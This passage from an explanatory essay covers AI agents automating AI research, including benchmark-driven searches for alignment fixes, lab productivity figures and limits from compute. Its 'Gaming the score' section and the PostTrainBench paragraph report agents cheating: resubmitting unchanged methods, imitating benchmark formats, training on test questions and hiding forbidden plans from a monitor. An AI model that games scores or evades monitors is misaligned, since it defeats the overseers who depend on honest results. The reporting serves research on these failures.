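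*DataDecide* (2025) tested how well small training runs predict which training data will work best in larger ones. Magnusson and colleagues trained models of several sizes on 25 datasets. The better of two datasets at 150 million parameters was also better at one billion in about 80% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. None of the eight extrapolation methods tested gave better decisions for the same computing power than ranking the datasets at one small size. These results are useful guidance for a step of less than sevenfold in model size, but the largest models have far more than one billion parameters.

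Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a case where a result from small models did not carry over. Anthropic gave agents powered by its Claude models the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. The floor was the weak supervisor's own score, and the ceiling was the strong model's score when trained on correct answers. In about a week, two human researchers recovered roughly 23% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. With a floor of 60% and a ceiling of 80%, these results would be scores of 64.6% and 79.4%.

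The agents designed every experiment themselves, although people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The method they found worked on the smaller models they were able to train, but it didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Anthropic could discover this only by trying the method on larger models.

### Benchmarks in place of use

The most detailed recent account of agents comparing training methods is by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to correct ten common faults in small language models, such as deception, complying with jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating these steps:

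1. An agent reads a survey of earlier research and a leaderboard of the results so far, then proposes a training method. It describes the method in a short paper that it can't change once it has seen the result.
2. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, reads the code. It rejects methods that use benchmark data or train on the output of a stronger model.
3. The method trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
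4. A separate evaluator tests the trained model on three to five benchmarks and posts the score.

For each benchmark, the evaluator calculates what share of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the method closed. It then takes the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps has an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of only 40%, so it ranks below a method that closes half of each gap. This makes it harder to score well by fixing one benchmark and ignoring the rest.

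The evaluator also disqualifies any method that causes a statistically significant drop in the model's score on three tests of general ability. It can still miss small losses and damage to abilities that the tests don't cover.

For every fault, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and it usually did so in simulated conversations designed to provoke the fault. When the agents optimised a single benchmark instead of several, the improvement did not generalise, so a score on one benchmark was a poor guide even to other tests of the same fault.

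The methods still did better than no training at all on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The test did not compare them with the methods they had beaten on the small model, so another method might have been better on the larger models.

#### Agents against human researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to propose training methods for seven of the faults. Each could spend up to eight hours on an idea. For all seven faults, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

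The contest was unequal, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers couldn't revise an idea after seeing how it scored. The agents' figure is also the highest of about 150 noisy scores, so the optimizer's curse inflates it. The comparison is better evidence of the value of trying many methods than of who has better ideas.

A second experiment tested the value of human ideas more directly. In 30 runs, an agent started from a human researcher's idea, which it could later abandon. In another 30, the agent chose its own starting point. The two groups did about equally well. Agents in both groups had already read the same published human research, so the result shows only that a specific human suggestion gave them little additional help.

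#### Gaming the score

Of the 1,601 methods that the agents proposed across all runs, Chen and colleagues flagged 39, or 2.4%, as cheating. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. One of these resubmissions reached the top three on its leaderboard. Wu and colleagues' error budget guards against such resubmissions because every attempt uses up part of it.

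In 10 cases, agents built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight they tried to hide a forbidden plan from the monitor (some cases fell into more than one group). None of these attempts reached the top three. The 2.4% figure includes only the cheating the monitors detected, and Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank and colleagues, 2026) is a public benchmark that gives an agent a base model, a target test and limited compute, and asks it to train the model to do well on the test. Some agents trained on the test questions, and others submitted a model that someone else had already trained. Both approaches raise the score, but it no longer measures the quality of the agent's training method.

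#### Research without a score

Many research questions have no benchmark. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, but they show that an agent can carry out experiments competently and still reach results that the people who know the question best won't accept.

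### What the laboratories report

*When AI Builds AI*, a report by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes public evidence on automated research inside AI companies as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary releases from the companies themselves. It also describes existing benchmarks as insufficient for measuring or forecasting how automated research will develop.

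#### Faster training code

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The new code has to pass the same correctness checks as the old. According to Anthropic's own measurements, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

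This task avoids both substitutions. The agent can run the actual code, time it, and try again, and the score is the quantity it is trying to improve. But the agent is comparing implementations of one learning algorithm rather than different algorithms, since the faster code is supposed to train an equally good model.

Anthropic warns against reading the figures as real-world training speed-ups, because they depend on how inefficient the starting code is. If the original code wastes 98% of its running time, removing the waste makes it 50 times as fast. If an engineer has already cut the waste to 50%, removing the rest makes it only twice as fast. The rise from 3 to 52 on the same starting code is therefore better evidence that the models have improved than of how much faster Anthropic can train its next one.

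#### Choosing the next experiment

Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions when the researcher had gone off course. It gave different Claude models the session up to that moment and had them suggest what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. The judge preferred the suggestions from Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, in 51% of cases, and those from Mythos Preview in 64%.

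The judge knew the result of the researcher's choice, but nobody had carried out the model's suggestion, so the judge had to predict its result, just as the milk program has to predict the sale of a sixtieth crate. The results also depend on which moments were chosen. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's next step had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

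#### A quarter of the work

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of its work at this level in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at least collaborative, and none of the work it measured had reached AL5.

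Anthropic reported these figures itself, based on Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. The 26% also doesn't measure Claude's share of the progress. If Claude leads a thousand routine tasks while people make the two decisions that determine whether the next model is good, the index can be high even though the people remain indispensable.

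#### An automated intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour.

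That ratio counts hours of running time, so a day an agent spends on a failed attempt raises it as much as a day that leads to a discovery. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the ratio shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. In the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

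The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, which may be because agents let researchers compare more training runs. But the company's computing power had also grown a lot, and its figures don't separate the two possible causes. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

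#### An outside estimate

METR (2026), an outside organisation, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The argument relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because the sample was small and the questions were coarse and poorly framed.

METR later spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR reported in November 2026 that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. People remained in control and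 mostly used the models as assistants.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's rough estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. If that progress has doubled in speed, Anthropic would now be moving at 1.2 times its original speed without AI, so AI makes it about 1.7 times as fast. Staff who used the best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, partly because a person can get much faster at her own tasks without the company speeding up by the same factor.

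METR's estimate compares the period after a change with the period before it, as Schmidhuber's rule does. It has the same weakness, because nobody has observed how Anthropic would have done in 2026 without Claude. METR notes that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look more exceptional than it is. It adds that the scores may exaggerate the general improvement because they come from tasks that are easy to check.

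Readers can't verify much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

A company's own figures can be too low. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that Anthropic's public risk report of August understated the acceleration. Outside estimates have also been low. Zvi recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the METR report, that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

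### Altering oneself and altering a successor

When Claude Opus 4.8 trains a model with two billion parameters, it learns which methods suit that small model but doesn't test an alternative to itself. To apply the result to itself, it would have to assume that a method that makes the small model less sycophantic would have done the same for a much larger model with a different training history.

Opus 4.8 would need a second full-size training run to find out how it would have turned out under another training recipe, and Anthropic would have to provide the computing power. That run would produce a different model and leave the existing Opus 4.8's weights unchanged.

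Chen and colleagues came closer to an agent that trains its own replacement. They had Claude Sonnet 5 run training experiments on an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This version had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The model trained on the best set, which had about 2,400 examples, scored 65% in simulated conversations covering the ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

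The two scores are only partly comparable. Sonnet 5 chose its data by how well the resulting model did in these conversations, so some of the 65% may come from luck or overfitting to that test. Anthropic's training had to serve many other purposes. Chen and colleagues measured only these ten faults and didn't check whether the gains would survive further training on other tasks. Sonnet 5 also had less freedom than the agents in the main experiments, because it could write training data but not change the training method.

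Even so, the model trained in this experiment was a real candidate for the next generation, not an unrelated small model, so Sonnet 5's results needed no extrapolation to a larger size. If developers routinely used each model to improve the next, the line of models would evaluate and change its own way of learning, although no single model would do so to itself.

Whether an agent alters itself or a successor also affects what it can learn from the comparison. An agent that edits its own harness can run the old and new versions with the same weights and attribute any difference to the edit. A successor differs from its predecessor in millions or billions of weights. Its score shows whether the training recipe worked, but the agent needs further training runs to find out which parts of the recipe helped.

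A language model in use also learns in ways that these experiments hardly test. Its weights normally stay fixed, but it picks up information from its context and can keep notes. Chen and colleagues' agents began each attempt in a fresh session and relied on a file that recorded what they had tried. That file, the shared leaderboard and the rule for choosing what to try next made up the agents' own learning procedure, which they did not experiment on.

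The human researchers repeated the search for a remedy for sycophancy, removing one part of the system at a time. Without the literature survey, the best method closed 20.7% of the gap instead of 29.4%. Without the forum where agents read one another's results, it closed 17.1% instead of 23.3%. Internet access made no detectable difference. But each condition was run only once, and each run used five agents for up to two days. At $4 an hour per agent, one run can cost $960, excluding the graphics processors. Comparing ways of doing research is therefore expensive, as comparing ways of learning was for the photograph network.

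People also set the aims in all these cases. They chose the faults, approved the benchmarks, set the budget and decided which changes counted as cheating. According to McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

### Computing power and the feedback loop

Agents can write and check code much faster than people, but a training run takes as long as the hardware needs. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing which implies that the parts of a process that haven't become faster limit the speed of the whole. Suppose a research project takes six weeks of human work and four weeks of computing. If agents do the human part ten times as fast, the project takes 4.6 weeks instead of ten, which is 2.2 times as fast. Even infinitely fast agents would need the four weeks of computing, so the project could be at most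 2.5 times as fast.

Running more projects at once helps only if there are enough processors for all of them. A company with a fixed supply has to choose between many small runs and a few large ones. Many small runs give a more precise ranking at small sizes, while large runs reduce how far the company has to extrapolate. In the example with recipes A and B, one run at 10,000 uses as much computing power as a hundred runs at 100, but only runs near 10,000 would show that the curves cross. OpenAI describes computing power as a limit on progress that may become more important as other bottlenecks diminish.

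Better models can also make research faster, which leads to better models. Whether this feedback loop speeds up depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find. Suppose the first round of improvements takes 12 months and each round doubles the speed of research. If each round needs 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the rounds take 12, 9, 6.75 months and so on, and any number of them would finish within four years of the start. If each round needs three times as much work, they take 12, 18, 27 months and so on, so progress slows down even though research keeps getting faster.

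The four-year limit depends on every part of each round getting faster. If each round also includes three months of training that agents can't shorten, at most 40 rounds fit into ten years. Agents might be able to shorten the training by writing more efficient code, so Anthropic's code task is relevant to the loop despite the doubts about its absolute figures. METR saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding, according to Infobae, and its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation.

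Evaluation time also limits how many methods an agent can try. Chen and colleagues could test about 150 methods for a fault because each needed only half an hour of training and could be scored quickly on the benchmarks. They expect that some of the more serious faults will appear only when an agent works independently for days, and that alignment research may therefore fall behind capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get. If each of the 150 methods took a week to judge, five agents working in parallel would need 30 weeks for a search that now takes at most two days.
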